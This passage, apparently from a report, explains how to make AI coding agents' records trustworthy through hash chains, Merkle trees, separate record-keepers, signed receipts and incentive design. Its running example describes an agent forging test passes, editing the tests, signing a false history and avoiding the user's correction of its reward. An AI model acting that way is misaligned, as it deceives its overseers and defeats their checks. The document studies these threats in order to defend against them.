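To prove that the head of a hash chain covers an old entry, the log's operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, needed about 3 kilobytes.

The four entries in the billing log have hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The tree combines *a* and *b* into one hash, *g*, and *c* and *d* into another, *h*. It then combines *g* and *h* into the root, the single hash at the top, which serves as the head. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* uses the same kind of four-record tree to show that changing a record changes its hash and each hash above it, up to the root.

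An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 2, the failed test run, the operator supplies the entry and the hashes *a* and *h*. The auditor calculates *b* from the entry, combines it with *a* to get *g*, and combines *g* with *h*. If the result equals the published root, entry 2 is in the log that the root covers. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

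Doubling the size of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, which takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the company published a root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The operator supplies a single hash covering entries 5 to 7. The auditor combines the old root with this hash and compares the result with the new root. If somebody had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the operator could not find a hash that made the two roots fit. Some other sizes need more hashes, for example four to go from three entries to seven. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the upper limit on the number of hashes for a log of *n* entries as log₂ *n*, rounded up,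 plus one. For 1,048,576 entries, the limit is 21 hashes.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these trees. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and a mistaken or dishonest authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. Public logs let site owners look for certificates they didn't request. As with an agent's log, the tree doesn't prevent wrongdoing, and someone has to check the log to find it.

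Crosby and Wallach go further and treat auditing as part of the mechanism. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular head can freely alter the entries under it. Small proofs make frequent checks practical, and random checks work well against repeated tampering. If auditors check a random tenth of the heads and an operator tampers 50 times, each time in a way that only one head would reveal, the operator's chance of escaping detection is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But an agent may need to forge only one test result, and at the same audit rate it would have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

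### Missing endings and split views

Truncating a log, or cutting entries off its end, leaves a shorter log that is still valid. If the agent removes entries 2 to 4 of a four-entry log, entry 1 still verifies. The auditor can detect the missing entries only with information from outside the log, such as a published head with the number of entries it covers.

Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys provide another way to detect a shortened log. When a job ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder who shortens the log can't write a valid closing entry at the earlier point because the key needed for it has been erased. A crash can also leave the log without a closing entry, so a missing one is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

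A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. It might show the customer a log with the failed test and the auditor one without it. Both would pass every hash and proof check. Laurie and colleagues concede that such a split view defeats their auditing mechanisms, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The remedy is for outsiders, often called witnesses, to compare the heads they have received. A witness stores the last head it accepted, asks for a consistency proof before accepting a new one, and exchanges heads with other witnesses. If the customer and the auditor hold heads from different versions of the log, the operator cannot produce a consistency proof connecting them. Crosby and Wallach's scheme needs at least one honest auditor. It also requires whoever submits an entry to pass on the resulting head immediately, so that the submitter can't later help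 the operator remove the entry.

Logging machines can do some of this for each other. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so anyone who rewrites one log also has to deal with its old hashes in the others. A company could link the logs of fifty coding agents this way, but the links would add little if one administrator account controlled all fifty.

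### Write-once storage

Cryptography cannot stop someone from deleting a file. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. Cloud providers sell a software equivalent that blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. This is a permission like those on the company's own machines, but the provider enforces it.

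Write-once storage keeps the original entry, which a hash cannot do. If the agent alters entry 2 in the working copy, the auditor can still read the real result on the write-once disc. A hash can reveal that somebody has replaced the whole disc, provided the head is public. The two work well together, and Crosby and Wallach point out that their tree suits write-once media because its completed parts never change.

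Permanent records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as the customer details in an invoice used for testing. *aiAuthZ* avoids much of this conflict by encrypting the sensitive content and including only its hash in the chain. The system can then erase the content, keep the original entry, and add a new entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided about each tool call.

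### Two recorders built for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these techniques in one recorder. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of the code involved, and any other agent that had requested the action. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers. Every 100 entries form a Merkle tree with a root M(*t*), and the recorder publishes

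R(*t*) = H(M(*t*), R(*t* − 1))

Since each published value depends on the one before it, removing a whole batch breaks the sequence.

The complete system adds little overhead. In runs of 10,000 synthetic events, it took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign a transaction, but most of an agent's tool calls take longer than that. Overheads followed a similar pattern on 38 events from five real coding sessions.

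The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions and counted how often the checker noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

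The 90% figures understate how well the hash chain detects edits. It missed only edits to the last entry, which had no successor to hold its hash. An edit at a random place in the log would hit that entry one time in 10,000, and a separately stored head would catch it even then. The bottom row is more informative because only publication exposed a second version. The results confirm that the mathematics works as intended, but all the tampering was scripted, and nobody tried to steal the keys or delay a publication.

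Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all. *NovaFabric*'s seals and every other scheme described so far have the same gap, because a signed log cannot show events it never recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out.

The researchers consider a hash chain with write-once storage, without a blockchain, sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two organisations that already agree on a time-stamping service or a public log may find that cheaper than a blockchain. The researchers think a blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust, but they did not test it against the alternatives. Who controls the place of publication matters more than whether it is a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*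 (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control can provide evidence of tampering and still require outsiders to trust the operator.

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people who run agents on their own computers, with no provider to keep a log for them, are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents do. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to provide that record. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks them against permissions and a resource budget. Only PunkGo can add entries to the log, which is the same kind of Merkle tree that Certificate Transparency uses.

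PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second, with a median delay of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds depending on the type of action. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Generating the proof took 19 milliseconds because the software first loaded every hash in the log, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five entries directly in the database. The entry no longer matched its hash in the tree. Someone with full control of the computer could have rebuilt the tree as well, and Zhang does not claim to defend against that. PunkGo can export signed roots but doesn't yet publish them anywhere, so a lone user has nothing to compare them with.

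The larger weakness for anyone judging an agent's work is that PunkGo doesn't run the agent's commands. The agent runs them and reports the result, and PunkGo checks only the report's format. The billing agent could run the tests, see one fail, and submit the exit code for success. PunkGo would then protect the false result against any later change. Zhang accepts this and values the log as a record of who claimed what, and when.

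PunkGo doesn't log refused actions either. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, it logged the 15 it permitted and rejected the other five without an entry. Zhang chose this deliberately and describes logging refusals as a possible extension. A company would need that extension to find out whether its agent had tried to edit the tests.

### Draft formats for agent logs

At least two proposals for a common log format have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no standing as standards. Even Certificate Transparency 2.0, which the IETF reviewed and approved, has only experimental status.

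Dembowski (2026) submitted one of the two drafts, *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, in April, and it expires on 22 October 2026. Each log entry is a signed receipt containing hashes of the previous entry, the action's input, its result and the policy in force. Unlike PunkGo, the protocol requires an entry for every refused action, which the software must save before returning an error to the agent. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the other draft specifies a hash chain with optional signatures and has not been published externally.

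Dembowski acknowledges that anyone with both the signing key and write access to the file can rewrite the entire history and sign it again. The draft suggests publishing checkpoints or having a separate service also sign each entry. It also recommends keeping the agent's private key in a file that only the file's owner can read. On many developers' machines, the agent would run its commands under the account that owns this file, so it could read the key and sign a false history. The draft advises building the log outside the agent's process, but a second process under the same account would leave the key just as exposed, so the key has to belong to an account or a machine that the agent cannot use.

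## Giving the record to someone else: separate record-keepers and receipts

Accountants give the duties of authorising a payment, holding the money and keeping the books to different people. This is the separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson model. A cashier who also keeps the books can take $500 and enter it as a refund. If a colleague keeps the books, the till will hold $500 less than they show, and the cashier will need the colleague's help to hide the theft.

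An agent's records need the same division, because a tamper-evident log preserves whatever its author wrote, true or false. In the billing example, the agent holds the source code and a developer authorises the change, so somebody else should record the test results.

The effect on the false-pass rate *f* can be large. As before, *a* is for wrong fixes that pass an honest test run, and *g* is for attempts to forge a pass. Suppose a forgery now succeeds only if the record-keeper also goes along with it, through dishonesty or error, and that this happens with probability *c*. Then

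*f* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g* × *c*

Suppose an agent tries to forge a pass for 90% of its failures, and *a* is 2%. If it keeps its own record, *c* is 1 and a pass is almost no evidence that the fix is real, as in the earlier example. If a separate record-keeper accepts one in a hundred of these forgeries, *f* falls from about 90% to about 2.9%, even though the agent is no more honest. A pass then raises the chance that the fix is real from 50% to 97%.

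*c* stays low only if the agent holds none of the record-keeper's keys, because otherwise it could sign the false entry itself. The record-keeper must also have nothing to gain from a pass, unlike a contractor whose fee depends on one. The company still has to trust somebody, but contracts, audits and reputation influence a testing firm in ways they may not influence an AI model.

### Five possible signers

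A receipt is a signed or authenticated statement that a particular action took place, with its inputs and result. The table compares receipts by who signs them and assumes signers keep their keys secret. "Operator" means whoever runs the agent and its harness.

| Who signs | Whose dishonesty the receipt survives | Who can still produce a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | That of anyone without the agent's key | The agent |
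| The harness | The agent's | Whoever controls the harness, usually the operator |
| A separate proxy run by the operator | The agent's and the harness's | The operator |
| The service that received the action | The agent's, the harness's and the operator's | The service |
| The agent's side and the service | Either side's, if it invents or denies a request | The service, about what it did; both sides together, about anything |

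### When the agent signs

In Dembowski's draft format and in the Agent Passport System, another receipt project, the agent signs its own receipts. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, meant to address a threat other than an agent or operator falsifying its own records.

Such receipts can help a company that runs fifty agents, because no agent can sign in another's name or alter another's entries unnoticed. But an agent can still sign a false statement, such as "all tests pass" after a failed run, and the signature will verify. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about AI systems' decisions, lists among its limitations that anyone who holds a key can correctly sign a false report.

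A signature can still be useful between companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the record of what its own agents did in its own systems. The signature commits the company to the record's accuracy, though it does not prove that a recorded action took place.

### When the harness signs: NabaOS

A harness runs the agent's tools, so it receives the real results before the model does. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this to detect false statements about tool results. Its system, NabaOS, is meant for personal assistants that might report five emails when the search returned three, or describe a search that never took place.

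Some researchers want to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu objects that these proofs take minutes per query and don't show whether the output is true. If a model runs exactly as its developers intended but produces a false statement, the proof will still be valid.

When the model requests a tool call, the NabaOS harness runs the tool and creates a receipt with these fields:

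- an ID and the tool's name
- hashes of the input and of the raw output
- the number of results, and key facts taken from the output, such as names or prices
- the time of the call and how long it took
- a message authentication code

The harness keeps the secret key for this code. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID, so it can cite a receipt but cannot make one.

The model then writes its answer and labels each factual claim with a type and the ID of the receipt behind it. Basu adapted the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. If the model labels a claim as direct tool output, a checker finds the receipt, verifies its code, and compares the claimed numbers and facts with the recorded ones. For an inference, it checks that the facts the model started from are in the receipt. For a claim that nothing was found, it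 checks that the tool returned no results. A claim that cites an outside source needs a receipt showing that the agent fetched that source. The checker flags claims with no evidence as unverifiable.

In the billing example, suppose the official run had 41 passes and one failure, but the agent reports 42 passes. The report doesn't match the receipt. If the agent never ran the tests, there is no receipt.

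Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, 1,200 with a deliberately inserted error and 600 without. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative tested, a classifier that looked for statistical signs of made-up content, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean answers.

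By these figures, a correct answer passes 96% of the time and a wrong one 9%, a likelihood ratio of about 10.7. If half of an assistant's answers contained such errors, about 91% of the answers that passed would be correct.

The detection rate varied with the type of error:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| A claim that nothing was found, when there were results | 91.3% |
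| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These rates average 87%. Each type had the same number of scenarios, so the overall rate should also be 87%, not 91%. NabaOS missed about 6% of invented tool calls, which should be the easiest errors to catch because they have no receipts. The weak point is probably the step that finds claims in the model's prose and links them to receipts, not the cryptography.

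All the errors were made by editing correct answers, so the test did not include a model trying to get past the checker. Basu excludes four threats: tools that return false data, models that consistently mislabel their claims, theft of the secret key, and bad reasoning from true facts. Mislabelling would mostly help a model pass off inferences as results, because the checker can find invented calls and wrong counts without the labels.

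Tools that return false data are a bigger problem for coding agents. An agent that can edit the test program can make it print a pass. The harness will then issue a valid receipt for the false result, so the permissions on the test program still matter.

The authentication code in Basu's formula also leaves part of the receipt unprotected. It covers the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Someone with write access to the stored receipts could change "1 failed" to "0 failed" in those fields, and the code would still verify. A checker that still had the raw output could detect the change by extracting the numbers again, but having the code cover every field would be simpler.

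NabaOS offers no protection against the operator, who controls the harness and its key. *aiAuthZ* also uses a shared secret key for speed and acknowledges that its records cannot convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. Digital signatures would not stop an operator who holds the private key from signing false receipts.

### When the operator's proxy signs

A proxy is a separate program that passes requests from the agent to its tools or to outside services. If the proxy holds the signing key, an attacker who takes over the harness cannot use the key to forge receipts.

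*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a proxy that signs an agent's requests to services that need credentials, so an agent that bypasses the proxy cannot use those services. For each request, the proxy records which agent asked for which action, on whose behalf, and whether it allowed the action. It adds the record to a hash chain and sends the latest hash to the service along with the request. Every service the agent uses therefore has evidence against an operator who later rewrites the chain.

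The proxy does not see edits to local files, because they need no credentials. This matters a lot for a coding agent, which does most of its work on local files. The harness can report these edits, and the proxy labels the entries as coming from the harness.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy with separate signing keys for different kinds of information, such as verified tool results and statements by the user. The proxy has no function for signing the model's own prose, so the model cannot get the sentence "all tests pass" signed through the normal interface just by writing it.

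*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a receipt format for proxies that decide which tool calls to allow. It is another individual Internet-Draft, written mainly for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt is not evidence that a tool ran. If a proxy permits the test command, its receipt would be the same whether the tests passed, failed or never started. Recording the result requires a separate receipt, issued after the command finishes.

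The draft also sets conditions for treating evidence in a receipt as independent. The outside source must have signed its claim. Whoever checks the receipt must get the source's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and must have reason to believe that the receipt's signer does not control that key. Different keys aren't enough, since an operator can create as many as it likes.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a system for checking evaluations of agents. Its prototype gives separate keys to the program that admits jobs, the program that runs them and the auditor, but one operator controls all three. The separation can limit the damage from a bug or a stolen key, but an outsider still has to trust that operator.

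### When the receiving service signs: Sello

Figuera proposes that the services an agent uses sign the receipts, since they see its actions and are separate from both the agent and its operator. A bank can confirm whether an agent made a transfer, for example, and a code-hosting site can confirm which files it uploaded. Figuera traces the idea to Mesopotamian contracts from about 3000 BCE, which named witnesses and bore their seals. A modern parallel is Apple's AirTag, a tracking tag that relies on passing iPhones to report its location in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read.

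Figuera's protocol, Sello, distinguishes an agent's owner from its operator. If the billing company rents its coding agent from a vendor, the company is the owner and the vendor is the operator. Sello works as follows:

1. The agent receives an authorisation token, which contains the owner's public encryption key and can also list the logs to use. The token's issuer signs it.
2. The agent presents the token to a service. The service verifies the issuer's signature, then carries out the request or refuses it.
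3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied.
4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. The service sends the signed receipt to a public Merkle log, and the log returns an inclusion proof. Independent witnesses also sign the log's roots.
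6. The owner calculates the hash of the token and asks the logs for every receipt labelled with that hash.
7. For each receipt, the owner checks the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

Sello puts the encryption key inside the signed token, so changing the key invalidates the issuer's signature. This prevents the agent from substituting a key of its own, which would leave the owner unable to read the receipt.

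The hashes keep each receipt small, but the owner cannot reconstruct what happened from them. If a build service (a program that compiles code and runs its tests on another machine) returned 2,000 lines of test output, the owner would need a copy of those lines. The agent could withhold its copy, but if it changed the copy, the result would not match the hash in the receipt.

Sello's status field could also mislead a hurried manager. A build service might record "success" because it completed the run as requested, even though a test failed. The format lets services add their own fields, and a build service would need one for the test result.

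Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, and that the adversary controls the agent, the harness, the operator's network and all the operator's logs but does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key. The owner must also trust the token's issuer and whoever maintains the registry of service keys, since a false entry would make forged receipts look genuine. Figuera describes the current registry, a single signed file, as a stopgap.

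Under these assumptions, the adversary cannot forge or alter a receipt without breaking the signature scheme. Outsiders who read the public log cannot decrypt the receipts, but they can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same token. That alone could reveal when a company uses a particular supplier.

Sello limits the damage if someone steals a service's key. The thief can put any date inside a forged receipt but cannot choose when the log accepts it. Owners therefore reject receipts from that key if the log accepted them at or after the official revocation time. Receipts logged before the theft remain valid, but so do forgeries that the thief logged between the theft and the revocation.

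A service can also copy a genuine event into a new receipt to make it look as if the agent acted twice. Sello counts two receipts as one event if they match in service, token, action, hashes and time to the nearest second. A dishonest service can get around this by changing the time, and two genuine identical requests within a second will count as one.

If a service colludes with the operator, Sello cannot detect a false receipt from the receipt alone. Figuera partly addresses this by comparing receipts from several services. A real purchase might leave receipts from a shop, a bank and a delivery firm, so a lone receipt from the shop would look suspicious. But a test run may involve only one build service, and the company would have to pay another to repeat it for comparison. Sello also cannot reveal actions that involve no service. A log could return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts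 without failing any check.

In Figuera's benchmarks on a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the input and output. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds of processor time. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine and leave out the time needed to reach a public log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log afterwards, which avoids a delay, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

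### Why a service would sign

According to Figuera, no services were issuing Sello receipts in 2026, and none had a reason to, because the service does the extra work while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit. A signed receipt can also be used as evidence against the service in a dispute. Figuera suggests this might change if laws required receipts, if payment systems paid only the services that issue them, or if customers were willing to pay more for those services.

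x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services, already offers something similar. Its *Signed Offers & Receipts* documentation explains that a server can sign its price and terms when it asks for payment, and sign a receipt when it delivers. According to the documentation, this benefits sellers because customers can use receipts to show that their reviews come from real purchases, and verifiable transactions may make new customers more willing to buy.

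These receipts contain much less than Sello's. They include the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and, optionally, a transaction number, but no hash of what the server delivered. A receipt from a build service would show that the service answered a paid request, but not which code it tested or whether the tests passed. The server returns the receipt to the client that paid, so if that client is the agent, it can discard an inconvenient receipt.

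### When both sides sign

If only the service signs, it can invent a request. A dishonest build service could charge for 10,000 test runs that the agent never asked for and issue a valid receipt for each. Bilateral signing prevents this by having the agent's side sign the request and the service sign a receipt that covers both the signed request and the response. The service cannot produce the agent's signature for a request that was never made. Signing also makes it harder for the agent's side to deny its own requests.

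The agent's signature covers only the request, so it doesn't verify the service's account of what it did. A build service can accept a properly signed request, skip the tests and sign a result saying they passed.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a more demanding goal, agent non-repudiation. Before a session, someone specifies which kinds of action the record must cover, such as file writes or tool calls. For every such action, the record must link the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the session. Afterwards, neither the agent nor its operator can deny or change any of these without a checker finding the altered entry. The definition does not specify how to achieve this. Bilateral signing could provide part of it, but only for actions that involve a second party.

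Signet, a project that signs agents' tool calls, added bilateral signing, in which MCP servers sign their responses with their own keys. According to Signet's own description, this is for cases where the user controls both the agent and the server. The two signatures can then help trace a fault to one or the other, but they don't protect outsiders from the person who controls both. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes receipts with two signatures, one from the agent and one from the service that enforces the rules on it. If the operator runs that service, outsiders have no more protection than they would with a proxy.

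Two parties can also sign separate receipts and match them later. Farley's draft includes an optional reference number for this, which is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. Two systems that check the same action independently will calculate the same number. In one test, eight receipts from two systems matched. The hash leaves out the details of the action, though, so a match does not establish that both systems checked the same file or command.

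### Genuine receipts for false claims

An honest service can issue a genuine receipt that does not support what the agent says about it. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether the evidence is intact and belongs to this claim and this run from the question of whether it supports the claim.

To protect integrity, their system hashes together the claim and its exact position in the agent's answer, the passage cited as evidence, the sequence of events that led to the answer, and the version of the source. This prevents someone from combining genuine pieces that do not belong together. In the billing example, an agent might otherwise attach a real pass from Monday's code to a claim about Tuesday's.

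The system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions of this kind that the researchers tried. When they moved claims, a citation and a separate activity log detected only 18% of the changes. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the combined hash detected 99%. These results assume that the program that runs the agent and the one that records events both report accurately, so they don't apply to a harness that falsifies the record from the start.

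Checking whether the cited passage supported the claim was much harder. The basic version of the system accepted a claim if the passage contained at least half of the claim's distinct words, ignoring single-character words. Suppose the agent claims "42 passed, 0 failed" and cites a log that reads "41 passed, 1 failed". The rule drops the "0", finds two of the remaining three words in the log, and accepts the claim.

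Hu and colleagues found the same weakness when they altered valid evidence. The system rejected all 144 cases in which they tampered with things such as hashes, quotations or the order of events, but it accepted all 16 claims they had worded to fool the matching rule.

A stricter rule, which looks for conflicts between the claim and the passage, did better. On 384 claim-passage pairs labelled by human judges, it accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for word matching. On kinds of error not used to calibrate it, the rule accepted 9%, compared with 12.5% for an AI judge.

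Those error rates may be tolerable for a research summary, where the alternative is to read every source. For a test result, the company's software can read the number of failures directly from the receipt, so nobody has to judge whether the agent described the run fairly.

### A build receipt for the billing fix

A build service outside the sandbox can act as the record-keeper for the billing fix. It runs the protected tests on a fixed copy of the code, signs a receipt, and sends it directly to the company. This route is out-of-band, meaning the agent can't write to it or block it.

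Each item in the receipt prevents a particular trick:

| Item | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tested code | Get a pass for one version and deliver another |
| Hash of the tests and their settings | Pass a weakened set of tests |
| Number of tests that ran, passed and failed | Report "no failures" after a run with no tests |
| Job number and run number | Submit the same code repeatedly and show only the run that passed |
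| Hash of the full test output | Edit the output afterwards |

The run number matters when a test gives different results on different runs. If a wrong fix has a 10% chance of passing each time, an agent that submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. The receipt for that pass would be genuine, but the company would see from the run number that there had been earlier attempts. It should have the receipts for those attempts as well.

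Before releasing code, the company's release software should calculate the code's hash and look for a receipt that lists the same hash, the approved tests and no failures. It should check the receipt's signature using the build service's public key, which it should get from its own settings. If it accepted a key supplied with the receipt, the agent could create a new key and use it to sign a false receipt.

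The software must also refuse to release code that has no receipt. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) reports a test of this requirement in a system where the receiver of a message signs a receipt for it. In 1,600 checks with missing, altered or mismatched evidence, the system rejected every faulty receipt. It accepted 100 cases, all of which had no receipt and used a setting that made receipts optional.

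Who should run the build service depends on who needs to trust its receipts. If the company runs it, the receipt protects the company from a dishonest agent and from a rented harness. It does little for a customer who suspects the company of hiding a failed test, because the company holds the signing key. The customer would have more reason to believe receipts signed by an outside testing firm, provided the firm's fee does not depend on the result and the customer gets the public key directly from the firm. The firm would need access to the company's source code and tests.

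## Removing the agent's reason to fake success

An outside build service makes a false pass hard to produce, but an agent whose training rewards passes would still gain by producing one. A more capable agent also has more ways to get around the service, such as exploiting a flaw in the sandbox or using a password found in an old file. Incentive design tries to remove the gain, so that the agent has no reason to try.

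In the formula for the false-pass rate, *f* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g* × *c*, barriers lower *c*, the chance that an attempted forgery succeeds, while better incentives lower *g*, how often the agent attempts one. In the earlier example, *f* was 2.9%, with *a* at 2%, *g* at 90% and *c* at 1%. If a more skilled agent raises *c* to 30%, *f* climbs to 28%. If training had lowered *g* to 1%, *f* would be only 2.3% even with *c* at 30%.

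*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this case for AI systems in general. Developers can isolate or encrypt the process that scores an agent, but the researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They look instead for designs under which tampering would not help the agent, however capable it became.

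### Tracing incentives with diagrams

In reinforcement learning, developers give an agent a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A coding agent might receive a reward of 1 for a fix that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent has an incentive to forge a pass if forgery would raise its reward, whether or not it has anything like a human motive.

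Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An instrumental goal is a means of obtaining reward. The agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its reward. In the diagram, the event must therefore lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The billing agent has at least two such paths:

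- agent's edit → source code → test result → reward
- agent's edit → test program → test result → reward

The company wants the agent to earn its reward by doing the task, not by changing the test program. A file permission stops the agent from editing the test program, but if the permission fails, the agent can again raise its reward that way. Incentive design sets up the reward so that changing the test program no longer increases it.

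If the diagram of a design has no path, the agent has no instrumental goal and so no incentive to tamper. A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

### Two kinds of tampering

Reward-function tampering means changing the program that calculates the reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

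Input tampering gives the program false information without changing the program itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. In the billing example, an agent tampers with the reward function if it edits the scoring program so that every run counts as a pass, and with the input if it writes a false test log for the unaltered program to read.

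Special-casing the tests is neither kind of tampering, because the scoring program and its inputs are genuine. They measure the wrong thing, a problem Everitt and colleagues leave open, so even a complete solution to tampering would not reduce *a*.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. At each step, the agent receives

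reward = θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

Each θ is either +1 or −1. They start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. When the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip either number by standing on one of two other squares.

An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, although the user values the result at 0.

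One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If S(*t*) is the state of the grid at step *t* and Θ(*t*) is the pair of numbers in force at that step, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S(*t*); Θ(*t*)) over future steps. With this remedy, an agent planning at step *k* maximises the sum of R(S(*t*); Θ(*k*)) instead, so flipping a switch later adds nothing to the sum.

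The result still depends on how the agent plans. If it considers that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it walks around the user to prevent the correction and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will always pursue its current goal, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. Its direct route crosses the user's square, the user corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds.

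Another remedy treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that the agent cannot alter. This agent goes straight to the user to learn the goal. It gains nothing from false evidence but does gain from more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. In a variant, the agent works out which reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a harmless routine, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that reward function.

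In the input-tampering version of the grid, the agent and its reward function see only four squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary learner covers all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

A reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input could give no reward for faking success. In the example, it might give a reward only if the agent takes one step up and one step to the right, then stops. That works, but anyone who can write such a rule could program the route directly. The alternative is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still keep track of where the real ones are, so it gets no reward for the fake.

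Each remedy depends on how developers build and train the agent:

| Remedy | Behaviour in the example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current reward function and ignore later changes to it | Gathers diamonds | Training produces an agent that plans as if its goal will not change; the reward function affects the world only through the agent and scores only the state of the world |
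| Do the same, but allow for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | As above, except that the agent foresees its changed behaviour; the reward function also gives no clues about how the world will develop |
| Treat corrections as evidence | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds | The designer correctly specifies how feedback relates to the goal, including feedback the agent has corrupted |
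| Use the reward function a harmless routine would have led to | Gathers diamonds | The agent can learn how the user would have responded |
| Reward the whole history | Delivers the real diamond | The history shows whether the agent did the task, and the reward function can recognise this |
| Reward the agent's beliefs | Delivers the real diamond | The reward function can interpret the beliefs; observations sometimes reveal the truth; the agent plans as if its model of the world will not change |

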